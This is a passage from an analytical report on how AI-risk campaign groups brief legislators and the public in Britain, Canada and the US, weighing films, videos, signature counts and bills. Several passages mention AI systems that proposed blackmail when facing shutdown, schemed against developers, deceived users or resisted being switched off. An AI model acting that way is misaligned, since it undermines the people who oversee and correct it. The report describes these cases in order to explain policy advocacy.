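Campaigners have reached their largest audiences through online video. ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A video that ControlAI paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them.

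Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, says the aim is to close an "awareness gap with the public". Any effect these videos have on legislators will mostly come through constituents, and a view count doesn't show how many viewers vote in a given district or contact their legislator.

The techniques that attract viewers may also put staffers off. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the idea of blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, after which it reached 10 million views. The new title is an example of what National Journal's respondents disliked about video. Sponsored presenters may also not be convinced of the risk themselves. Hank Green, the creator behind *SciShow*, takes the warnings seriously but told the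 newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

### Bernie Sanders films his briefing

Most briefings are private, and the public learns of them only if someone talks about them. But Senator Sanders released a film of his meeting with Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers. A two-minute highlight went viral on Twitter, according to MIRI, and a fuller version runs nine minutes.

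The film let other people watch Senator Sanders take the warning seriously, which may have made the subject safer for his colleagues to raise. It can't have persuaded Sanders himself, since he was in the room during filming. No one has measured whether any other senator or staffer saw it.

Sanders then hosted a panel of American and Chinese researchers on 29 April. It lasted about 75 minutes, and his team livestreamed it from the Capitol (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026). He exaggerated when he told viewers that the Senate had not seriously discussed the existential threat. Bender and Hanna noted in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) that Senator Chuck Schumer had devoted one of his nine AI Insight Forums to it, with people from MIRI present.

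Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI companies are doing now, and Sanders's change of mind dismayed them. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, a policy director at Northeastern University, had asked people in Washington what caused it. "No one seems to know," she said. She guessed that Sanders distrusts the technology companies and warmed to other people who oppose them.

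Maréchal opposes the campaign, so she had no reason to flatter it by crediting MIRI, but her contacts may not have known. The briefing came first, then the panel, and then a bill in September. That order would be expected if the briefing had influenced the senator, but also if he was already worried and asked for the briefing for that reason.

### "The AI Doc"

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas in late March 2026. Daniel Roher, the director, tries to work out whether AI will turn out well while he and his wife prepare for a baby. Yudkowsky and Sam Altman both appear in it. MIRI contributed only two interviews to the film, but rated it as comparable to its own book as a way to alert policymakers and the public.

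The film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, according to its team's figures as reported by MIRI. MIRI adds that an average documentary earns less in its whole run. MIRI had asked supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, bring groups or hire whole cinemas, and had offered possible financial help. As with the book, some of the sales therefore reflect existing supporters' response to these requests. MIRI conceded that the film had not reached a "critical mass", and asked for help again when the film moved to the streaming service Peacock.

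Eighty thousand tickets is about one for every 4,250 Americans. By Petersen's count of 15 staffers per member, House members employ roughly 6,500 people. If these staffers had seen the film at the same rate as other Americans, one or two of them would have seen it in those ten days. People who work in politics are probably much more likely than average to watch a documentary about AI, so the real number is probably higher, but nobody has published a figure. The trailer's 5.8 million YouTube views don't show how many staffers saw the film.

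In May, two months after the film's release, Siskind and Gormely (2026) wrote in *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* that congressional staffers needed to see it. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, so their recommendation could influence offices that would ignore MIRI, though it is not evidence that anyone followed it. They also admired the film for leaving the argument between Yudkowsky and Altman unresolved, and one question they took from it was whether the most powerful models could stay under American control. A staffer who shared that worry after seeing the film might well oppose an international halt.

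Campaigners try to supply the missing conclusion after the film. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose co-founders appear in it, offers viewers a discussion guide, seven policy principles and a movement to join.

### Films that presidents watched

The best-known story of a film influencing a president is about *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. According to the story, the film turned Ronald Reagan from a hawk into a supporter of disarmament and helped bring about the 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles.

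On 10 October 1983, Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David. Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". This is unusually good evidence that the film affected him emotionally, because he wrote it at the time and was not trying to impress the public. But he recorded no change of policy. He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to maintain a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, which he already believed.

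Gizmodo compared Reagan's two diary entries on the film and argues that he thought it vindicated his tough approach to the Soviets. The second entry, from 18 November, supports this. In it he called the film anti-nuclear propaganda and expected his secretary of state to go on ABC after the broadcast and argue that it showed why the administration should carry on as it was. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also briefed him that day on what the country would do in a nuclear attack, and he described the briefing as sobering. If his attitude did soften, that briefing could have contributed as much as the film, and so could Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985.

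About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast on 20 November, according to the notes published with Reagan's entry for that day. The size of the audience helps explain why his administration thought it had to send someone on air to answer the film. It can't have affected Reagan's own reaction, because he had seen the film almost six weeks earlier.

In 2023 Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. The story comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". People often tell the story as if the film had led to the long executive order on AI that Biden signed that October.

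That is an aide's recollection, given while he was publicising the order, and it suggests that the film added to an existing concern. The White House had called in the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and had heard how AI could clone a voice. Biden gave no public account of how the film affected his thinking.

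Politicians also use films to explain a worry they already have. At a House hearing on competition with China, the Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi opened by playing a clip from the 1999 film *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army", as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

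## How are lawmakers in Britain and Canada briefed, and how many are won over?

ControlAI has based its British campaign on private meetings with legislators, which it has described in unusual detail. Unlike someone reading a book or watching a film, a legislator in a meeting can question whatever sounds implausible, and has to respond to a request at the end. Nearly all the figures come from ControlAI or people who work with it.

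### Getting the meeting

When ControlAI began in autumn 2024, it had no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, but this was slow and there were few of them, so she began writing to members without an introduction. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She thinks they valued the meeting because neither they nor their staff had time to research the subject themselves.

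Many messages get no reply. García Martínez assumes the recipients' inboxes are full and politely writes again until one of her messages is near the top at the right moment. She says nobody has been angry with her for this, and some have thanked her. She has also got meetings by greeting members by name in the lobby. Before a meeting, she searches Hansard, the official record of debates, for what the member has said about AI.

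García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, according to her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She met the parliamentarian in 126 of them and only staff in the other 14. About 42 percent of the sample were MPs, 35 percent were members of the House of Lords and 22 percent sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. She had expected Labour and Conservative members to react differently, but found that party mattered less than experience, such as a background in computer science or work on environmental problems that need many countries to cooperate.

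### Forty-five minutes

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attend. They show the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories before making any arguments. If the parliamentarian looks surprised, García Martínez says that she was surprised too and wondered what was worrying the people who build this technology. That question leads into an explanation of how AI works, which the parliamentarian now has a reason to listen to.

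García Martínez bases her explanation on the slogan "AI is grown, not built", from *The Compendium*, a 2024 text by Connor Leahy, Gabe Alfour and others. The slogan contrasts neural networks with ordinary software, which its engineers broadly understand. She quotes a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that researchers understand perhaps 3 percent of how AI systems work. She reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to.

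To show that such behaviour is real, she describes experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, and often brings an article about them from *The Times*. She explains that a system can scheme without being conscious or evil, because it only has to work out, correctly, that its developer's plan is not the best way to reach its own goal.

García Martínez then compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must prove that a bridge can bear several times its maximum load, drug companies must put new medicines through several phases of trials, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. She argues that if AI is comparably dangerous, its developers should have to meet comparable standards. Anyone who disagrees must argue either that the other industries' standards are excessive or that AI is not like those industries. Parliamentarians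 usually follow this easily, and she finds that the main risk is that they discuss bridges for the rest of the meeting.

This argument is a good case for making companies demonstrate safety before they release a product, but ControlAI eventually wants more than that. Regulators can approve bridges because engineers know how to calculate what a bridge will bear, whereas ControlAI holds that nobody can do the equivalent for superintelligence. A listener who also accepts this claim may conclude that governments should ban superintelligence, while one who accepts only the comparison might settle for a licensing system.

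The advisers also bring evidence that the subject is popular. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to design, 79 percent of Britons supported a national AI regulator and 87 percent wanted developers to have to prove their systems were safe before release. Neither figure measures concern about extinction, but politicians can infer from both that calling for regulation is unlikely to lose them votes. García Martínez carries recent newspaper articles for the same reason, and parliamentarians often ask to keep them.

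Some objections rest on beliefs that people state only when pressed. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks, since "that is what boards are for". García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly. Others are defeatist and point out that governments have failed even to get the most harmful videos off the internet. She replies that this is a reason to act before a technology is released.

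She wants parliamentarians to leave with an argument they can repeat. A member who supports the campaign will have to give colleagues and constituents a better reason than that some nice people made a compelling pitch. Members also need something to do. After one stopped her halfway through and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she began mentioning the next steps earlier in the conversation. The first is to support ControlAI's statement. At the end, she asks whether a colleague might be interested, and requests an introduction if that person proves hard to reach.

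### What the signatories put their names to

ControlAI's British statement has three short paragraphs. The first reports the experts' warning about extinction. The second praises specialised AI for its benefits to science, medicine, growth and public services, and contrasts it with superintelligence, which it calls a threat to security. The last is a call for Britain to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation.

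Staffers and MPs who saw the text early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The text is otherwise easy to sign. Its praise for specialised AI keeps a signatory from looking hostile to technology. The request concerns something the government had already promised, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing Labour policy. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page tells members who want to appear as supporters to send "a quick email".

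The statement doesn't mention a ban. García Martínez writes that ControlAI used it to raise awareness and build a coalition, and moved on to the case for prohibiting superintelligence as parliamentarians came to understand the issue. A signature is therefore better evidence that someone is open to further conversation than that they would vote for a ban.

### How many sign

By mid-May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. A year later, about 48.5 percent of the lawmakers briefed had done what ControlAI asked, according to lgonza and a co-author. By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after the systematic outreach began, ControlAI had 125 signatories. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

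ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then. Dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings gives 78 percent, which is much too high as a conversion rate because some signatories replied by email and never had a meeting, while others signed in person before the meeting started. The 48.5 percent figure excludes both groups and covers only politicians who were not already supporters when they sat down. Some of the 160 meetings, such as the one with the prime minister's office, can't have produced a new parliamentary signature.

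The same figures suggest that at least 47 or so signatures didn't come from a briefing. Even if all 160 meetings had been with politicians who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5 percent would have produced only about 78 signatures. Constituents' emails account for perhaps five to ten of the 47, by lgonza's estimate. Most of the rest probably came through colleagues or from replies to ControlAI's own messages.

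The rise from a third to nearly a half is larger than it looks, because the later figure seems to cover the whole campaign. If about 23 of the first 70 lawmakers signed, and about 78 of all 160, then around 60 percent of those briefed after May 2025 signed. This assumes that nobody in the first group changed their mind later, though some may have. Better explanations by ControlAI could account for part of the improvement, but the later meetings also included lawmakers whom colleagues had recommended, and they could see that dozens of others had signed without harm. The two rates may also use different definitions.

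Both rates apply only to people who agreed to a meeting. Someone who gives 45 minutes to an unknown campaign group is presumably more curious than the many who never answered. About 46 MPs had signed by May 2026, roughly 7 percent of the 650 in the Commons. If ControlAI briefed the other 93 percent, probably fewer than half of them would sign.

García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, because each took a risk few colleagues had taken. From ten to about 40 or 50, numbers rose steadily as she held more briefings. After that, by her account, each new supporter took less effort to win over, because existing ones made introductions, meetings became easier to arrange, and MPs could see colleagues they trusted taking part. She also credits outside events, particularly sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development, which led some parliamentarians to ask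 whether existing law was adequate.

The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, including public figures such as Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs ControlAI. Growth does not seem to have kept accelerating after December. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's chief executive, gives a total of more than 110 at the end of January. On that figure, ControlAI added at most 15 supporters in the next three months, or about five a month, compared with an average of nearly eight over the whole campaign. At the end of July the press was still reporting "more than 125". ControlAI may have already reached most of the receptive members, or its three parliamentary advisers may have been spending their time on legislation by then.

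### Comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 supporters in sixteen months is a lot. Three of those campaigns sought the support of individual parliamentarians on a similar scale. They were the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, and the climate campaigns run by Zero Hour and Friends of the Earth. The monthly rates below are calculated from the study's totals. MPs have a separate column because ControlAI and Zero Hour also counted peers, and ControlAI counted members of the devolved legislatures as well.

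| Campaign | Supporters | Months | Supporters per month | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | about 2.9 | about 3 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| Friends of the Earth | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

Counting all supporters, ControlAI recruited slightly faster than the People's Pledge, twice as fast as Zero Hour, and a little more slowly than Friends of the Earth, which had several times as many staff. ControlAI also had a harder start, because few parliamentarians had heard of superintelligence when it began. The People's Pledge had a wealthy Labour donor as its chair, Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch, and a poll had already found that 61 percent of the public wanted a referendum. Friends of the Earth had a coalition of more than 100 organisations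 as well as its letter-writers.

ControlAI compares much less favourably when only MPs are counted. It recruited them at the same rate as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. Peers and devolved members can speak, ask questions and influence colleagues, but MPs decide whether a British government has a majority for a law.

The rate for Friends of the Earth is probably too low. It is averaged over the 42 months from the campaign's launch until the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008, but the government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the launch. If most of the 412 MPs signed before that announcement, the rate was closer to 23 a month.

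According to lgonza and the co-author, direct briefings also produced more supporters per staff member than other methods. ControlAI recruited about 31 parliamentarians a year for each person working on Parliament. Zero Hour recruited about 45 a year with one or two people doing that work, or 22 to 45 each. Which group recruited more per person depends on whether Zero Hour had one person or two, which is unclear from the study. Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters to put pressure on MPs.

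Members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, wrote the study, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They published the parts of their assessment so that others could criticise them. They chose the eight comparators by hand, for variety, and all were well known and relatively successful. Leaving out failed campaigns makes ControlAI look worse if anything, but a different eight could have changed the ranking.

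The campaigns also asked for different things. Friends of the Earth asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that seldom leads to a debate and commits an MP to almost nothing. The paper rates ControlAI's request as a high level of commitment and the People's Pledge's as moderate. This ranking seems doubtful, because 81 Conservative MPs had to defy their party's instructions to vote for a referendum in October 2011, whereas ControlAI's signatories asked the government to do what it had promised.

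There was no control group either, and nobody chose at random which parliamentarians to brief, so nobody knows how many would have become worried about superintelligence anyway. Lgonza and the co-author concede this, but argue that ControlAI must have been the main cause because parliamentarians had spoken out so strongly only in Britain. ControlAI certainly caused people to sign its own statement, since nobody else was circulating it. Its effect on their beliefs is less clear, because other groups were also at work. The MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for their help (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

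### Are the signatories committed?

A reader of *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an article defending ControlAI's approach, tried to check how much the signatures meant. The campaign had 112 signatories at the time, and the reader counted 35 MPs among them. The reader picked five of the MPs at random and searched for what they had said about AI. Only one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. For the other four, the reader found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images or the climate effects of data centres. The reader also found that 33 MPs had signed a recent motion on the dangers of AI chatbots, and concluded that it isn't very hard to get about 35 MPs to sign a statement critical of AI.

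Someone speaking for ControlAI replied that the article claimed only that 112 politicians had signed a statement about extinction and superintelligence, after experts had warned that politicians would not tolerate such talk. ControlAI was right about that. Another reader objected that signing a vague statement is easy, and that legislators would need to be much more deeply persuaded to pass a law that costs companies a lot of money. Both points can be true, and a sample of five is too small to show how many signatories were paying attention.

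But a campaign may not need most of its signatories to be active. Earlier in 2026, the sceptical reader had looked through Lake's Facebook page and decided that AI was not a priority for him. Lake later secured a debate in the main chamber of the Commons on 19 November 2026. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that Lake would call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for restrictions on what he calls runaway machine intelligence.

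Signatories and their allies had already raised the subject in the House of Lords. In the debate of 8 January 2026, a peer said the head of Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and urged ministers to recognise the threat publicly, according to Parallel Parliament. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that on 26 January a peer asked the government to start talking to other countries about superintelligence, quoting warnings from the head of MI5 and from the government's AI Security Institute. When the subject came up again on 3 February, the minister spoke of global governance "rooted in democratic values" in which innovation could flourish, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*.

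The debates did not commit the government to anything. ControlAI's critic pointed out that the Lords discusses five to ten subjects every working day. The head of a French group that does similar awareness work was still impressed that the Lords had discussed superintelligence twice in a month.

### The "kill switch" amendment

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment, NC12, would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. Computer Weekly and others called it a "kill switch".

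UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would let the minister use the power only with reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised and that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this. Severe harm on a large scale, for instance to human life or critical infrastructure, would also have to be reasonably likely. The minister would have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. According to lgonza, this was the first time proposed British legislation had recognised superintelligence as a threat to national security.

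The power seems better suited to an AI system like today's that goes wrong than to superintelligence. A minister could use it only after a network was compromised, and ControlAI itself argues that a superintelligent system would resist being switched off. The required report might have been more useful to the campaign because it would have forced the government to state a view.

Neither part seems to have survived. On 3 June, Parliament's website still listed the amendment as undecided. The Commons completed its work on the bill on 16 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Hansard (2026) records the minister's summary of his changes to the bill, which included making Ofcom the only regulator for data centres and updating the definition of cloud computing. He mentioned no power to shut down an AI system. The omissions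 the opposition complained about in its closing speech concerned Chinese components and outdated government computers. Time was not short, since an opposition MP teased the minister for hurrying with three hours left. The bill then went to the Lords, where a committee examined it in early September.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel went much further on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told the Commons that superintelligent AI would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

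According to Out-Law, ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can displace, circumvent or subvert the human authorities. This leaves ordinary AI products alone, but a developer may not know whether a system has that ability until it exists. The bill therefore adds powers to monitor and restrict work that might lead to such a system. Offenders could face large fines or prison. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban, without which a British law would have little effect on companies in California or China.

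Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

The letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement because its signatories asked for a ban that the government had already refused to support. At least two of them, John McDonnell and Lord Goldsmith, had backed the earlier campaign. If most of the others had too, roughly three-quarters of the 93 Westminster supporters ControlAI had in May were willing to go from regulation to prohibition.

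The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. MPs were due to consider it again on 13 November, but they probably never debated it, since six days later Lake described his own debate as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

### What the government has said

Ministers have given much the same answer since the campaign gained momentum. In December 2025, Narayan acknowledged uncertainty about superintelligence in a sentence that Baroness Lloyd, who speaks for the technology department in the Lords, had used word for word three weeks earlier. Lloyd had added that existing rules already applied to AI. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July 2026, the minister referred them to a forthcoming "regulation for growth" bill and to the AI Security Institute. ControlAI's statement had asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, and Lake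 still had to demand it in November.

The prime minister's language has changed more. Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer by July 2026, gave his AI minister the right to attend cabinet. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, called the appointment significant. In September Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI when MPs questioned him in the Commons. He has since described Britain as "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on the subject.

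ControlAI can claim some credit, because it has briefed the prime minister's office and some of the MPs who ask such questions. But Burnham had other reasons to speak. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* links the September questions to an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI would threaten human survival within ten years at more than 10 percent. Newspapers had also just reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from Britain's testing institute. A prime minister would have faced questions about that even without ControlAI. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the government still could not agree in October on how far any rules should go or which risks they should cover.

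### Canada

ControlAI's Canadian campaign is largely the work of one employee, who by May 2026 had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or eleven a month. In Britain, three advisers had together held about ten meetings a month. This is partly because British briefings usually take two people. The Canadian employee could also use a tested presentation and point to supporters in another parliament. Lgonza takes the Canadian results as a sign that the method works outside Britain.

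They show at least that Canadian lawmakers will agree to a meeting. But neither lgonza nor Miotti says how many of the 100 then took a public stance, so there is no Canadian conversion rate to compare with the British 48.5 percent.

The main result so far is a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, which Miotti credits to ControlAI's work. MIRI reports that its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified in late 2025 before the House of Commons committee responsible for privacy and ethics. Miotti and a colleague also gave evidence, as did Connor Leahy, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher David Krueger. Hearings are harder to secure than signatures because they take up committee time and put witnesses' claims on the public record, where members can challenge them.

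All the witnesses Miotti names already regarded superintelligence as a grave danger, though the committee may have heard from others he had no reason to list. Neither he nor lgonza quotes a committee member saying that a briefing prompted the hearings, but the timing makes it plausible. Their accounts, from March and May 2026, mention no recommendation, bill or government commitment that followed the hearings. By then ControlAI had started a new Canadian campaign to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is much more than it first asked of British parliamentarians.

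## How is the case made in Washington?

One campaigner's 50 to 70 meetings at the US Congress in 2023 were with staffers and led to introductions to only two members. In Britain, García Martínez met the parliamentarian in person in nine out of ten of her briefings.

Congressional staffers differ in influence, so it matters which one takes the meeting. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus, a campaigner who held such meetings, ranks the usual posts from most to least influential: chief of staff, legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and interns and fellows. Orpheus mostly met assistants and correspondents. The ranking isn't fixed, because each member runs the office as they like, and an intern whom the member trusts on AI can have more influence than a senior colleague who knows nothing about it.

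### Cold emails in 2023

Orpheus worked for the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and was helping the center respond to a federal consultation on AI. Few people in the field could say how Congress would react to their ideas. Most of the 10 to 20 specialists Orpheus consulted had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one prominent figure asked Orpheus not to go. In May and June, Orpheus sent a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy and was surprised by how many replied.

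Orpheus had expected people to laugh at talk of extinction, but many staffers found it plausible and were grateful to meet someone who could explain what a language model is. They usually said they were glad somebody else was working on the problem. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing AI legislation or helping to lead work on someone else's. Orpheus counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, and thinks finding them was most of what the trip achieved.

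Staffers kept asking to see a draft bill, but Orpheus didn't have one. The Center's response to the consultation was more than 20 pages long, so halfway through the trip Orpheus began bringing a one-page summary instead. Orpheus also regretted not bringing business cards.

At the time, Orpheus mentioned loss of control over AI only as one item in a list of dangers, but would now emphasize it more. In a later note, Orpheus explains that Washington's standard response to a dangerous new technology is to make sure America develops it first. A staffer who learns only that AI is powerful may therefore decide that the country should build it faster. To reach a different conclusion, the staffer also has to understand why an AI system might not do what its American developers want.

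### Committees and their chairs

A reader who had tried to work on AI policy in Washington since 2018 complained that Orpheus's account never mentioned committees or their chairs. The reader thought that a fifth of the members hold more than four-fifths of the power, and that members in the weaker half are the easiest to meet because their offices want to seem influential and make visitors feel heard. These proportions are one person's impression, and the reader admitted to having done badly in Washington. But Orpheus had emailed widely and met whoever answered, so the sample could easily have been friendly offices with little say over AI.

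Orpheus agreed that committees, and especially their chairs, were extremely important. The chair, who comes from the majority party, chooses which bills the committee discusses and can block the others by never taking them up. A campaign therefore needs a chair who doesn't object to its bill and at least one committee member who will keep asking for it. The leaders of each chamber usually follow the advice of a nonpartisan official, the parliamentarian, on where to send a bill. Advocates of an AI bill have to guess which one to three committees in each chamber will receive it. If several do, any of them can stop it.

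After a committee approves a bill, party leaders still have to schedule a vote, and even members of Congress may have to petition them to do so. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) describes a letter in which representatives urged their own leaders to act on recent "warning shots" before a true catastrophe.

Control of the committees will also change when Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, as reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). Advocates who spent the past two years getting to know the staff of Republican chairs will have to start again with different people, while those who know Democrats may find their contacts much more useful.

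### 406 meetings

The Center for AI Policy tried to build these relationships full-time. Four volunteers with no political experience started it in June 2023, and most of them soon left. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety lawyer, then managed the staff, drafted legislation and wrote the funding applications himself. By January 2025 he had a team of ten, including three lobbyists who had each worked on Capitol Hill for at least a decade.

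The Center held 406 meetings with congressional offices in just under two years, or 50 to 60 a quarter. Green-Lowe writes that his team had a 30-minute meeting about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers, but 50 to 60 meetings would not cover most of the offices of Congress's 535 members. He may have been describing the last few months, when the Center was fully staffed, or a core group of a few dozen people on important committees.

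The Center's eight briefings reached more than 150 staffers and covered AI's effects on subjects they already followed, such as education. The briefings mainly served to introduce the Center to people who would not otherwise have met it. In February 2025 it also brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI, and Congressman Bill Foster spent half an hour touring the exhibits.

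The Center had a bill to show people, which Orpheus had lacked in 2023. Its model Responsible AI Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to pay for an independent audit. A small federal office would check the audit and could block the system's release. Victims could sue over an AI disaster that caused at least $1 billion in damage, and wholesalers would have to report large sales of specialised AI chips. The Center published the bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy, hoping to attract Republicans.

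The bill did not ban superintelligence, although Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better. Whenever his team raised a ban or a pause, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When they proposed mandatory audits, they were invited back to see more senior staff. He also argued that his bill would prepare the government for a later halt, because officials had no list of the country's data centres and wouldn't know whom to stop.

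The Center's clearest successes were small. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe declined to name the offices because that would breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check the claim. Other results are public. Three bill sponsors quoted the Center in their press releases, and it was the only listed endorser of a $5 million bill to help laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA. Tom Kean Jr., a congressman it had endorsed, later wrote to the heads of AI companies in language that echoed the Center's survey of candidates.

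A former employee who tried to assess the Center's impact concluded that nobody really knows whether it had any. That seems right, because the Center was building relationships for a future crisis in which Congress would suddenly want advice, and it closed before it could find out whether anyone would ask for its help.

### Why the Center closed

In spring 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the Center would have to shut down within 30 days unless it found more money. It had received several grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but most of the field's other institutional donors had turned it down.

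The former employee at first blamed the donors' dislike of advocacy. People who knew the donors' thinking disagreed and pointed to the Center's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Two members of its founding team had also left early. The employee came to accept that these mistakes mattered more than they first seemed to.

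Donors also had general reasons for caution. A failed research paper usually just wastes money, but a clumsy lobbyist can make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, and Congress seldom repeals laws. Tax rules discourage donors too, because gifts to American groups that lobby without strict limits aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations can't fund those groups at all. By the employee's rough estimate, direct advocacy gets about $20 million of the $800 million the field spends each year.

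The employee still thought the field needed a successor to the Center that would speak frankly about catastrophe, and another organisation to train advocates. More than ten programmes trained people for AI safety research, but none prepared them to go straight into lobbying.

### Asking Congress for a ban

ControlAI began briefing Congress in mid-2025, soon after the Center's appeal for money. Its American director is Connor Leahy, an AI researcher and co-author of *The Compendium*. ControlAI asks for a global prohibition on developing superintelligence, a request that Green-Lowe's team had found would end a meeting. It refuses to support measures that don't address extinction, including moratoriums on data centres.

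ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff. It would probably have changed its request if the blank stares had continued, so the number of briefings suggests that a ban is easier to discuss now than in 2024. But the figure combines members and staffers, and ControlAI gives no American conversion rate to compare with the British 48.5 percent. Agreeing to a meeting commits an office to very little. Green-Lowe observed that even an unwelcome group can usually see a junior staffer once or twice, because meeting the group is easier than offending it.

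PauseAI US sends volunteers instead of professional lobbyists. At its 2026 conference in Washington, it taught them how to lobby and then sent them to meetings. An organiser had booked meetings for at least 60 volunteers. They first asked members of Congress to support a global treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, and also asked them to speak publicly about extinction risk. Their fallback request was support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

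The script took account of lawmakers' committees, which the 2023 meetings had not done. Volunteers asked members of the foreign affairs committees for a hearing on extinction and a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees for one on domestic regulation. But constituents can't choose who represents them, and one participant from New Jersey noted that all of their group's representatives were Democrats, who had little influence over committees that Republicans then controlled.

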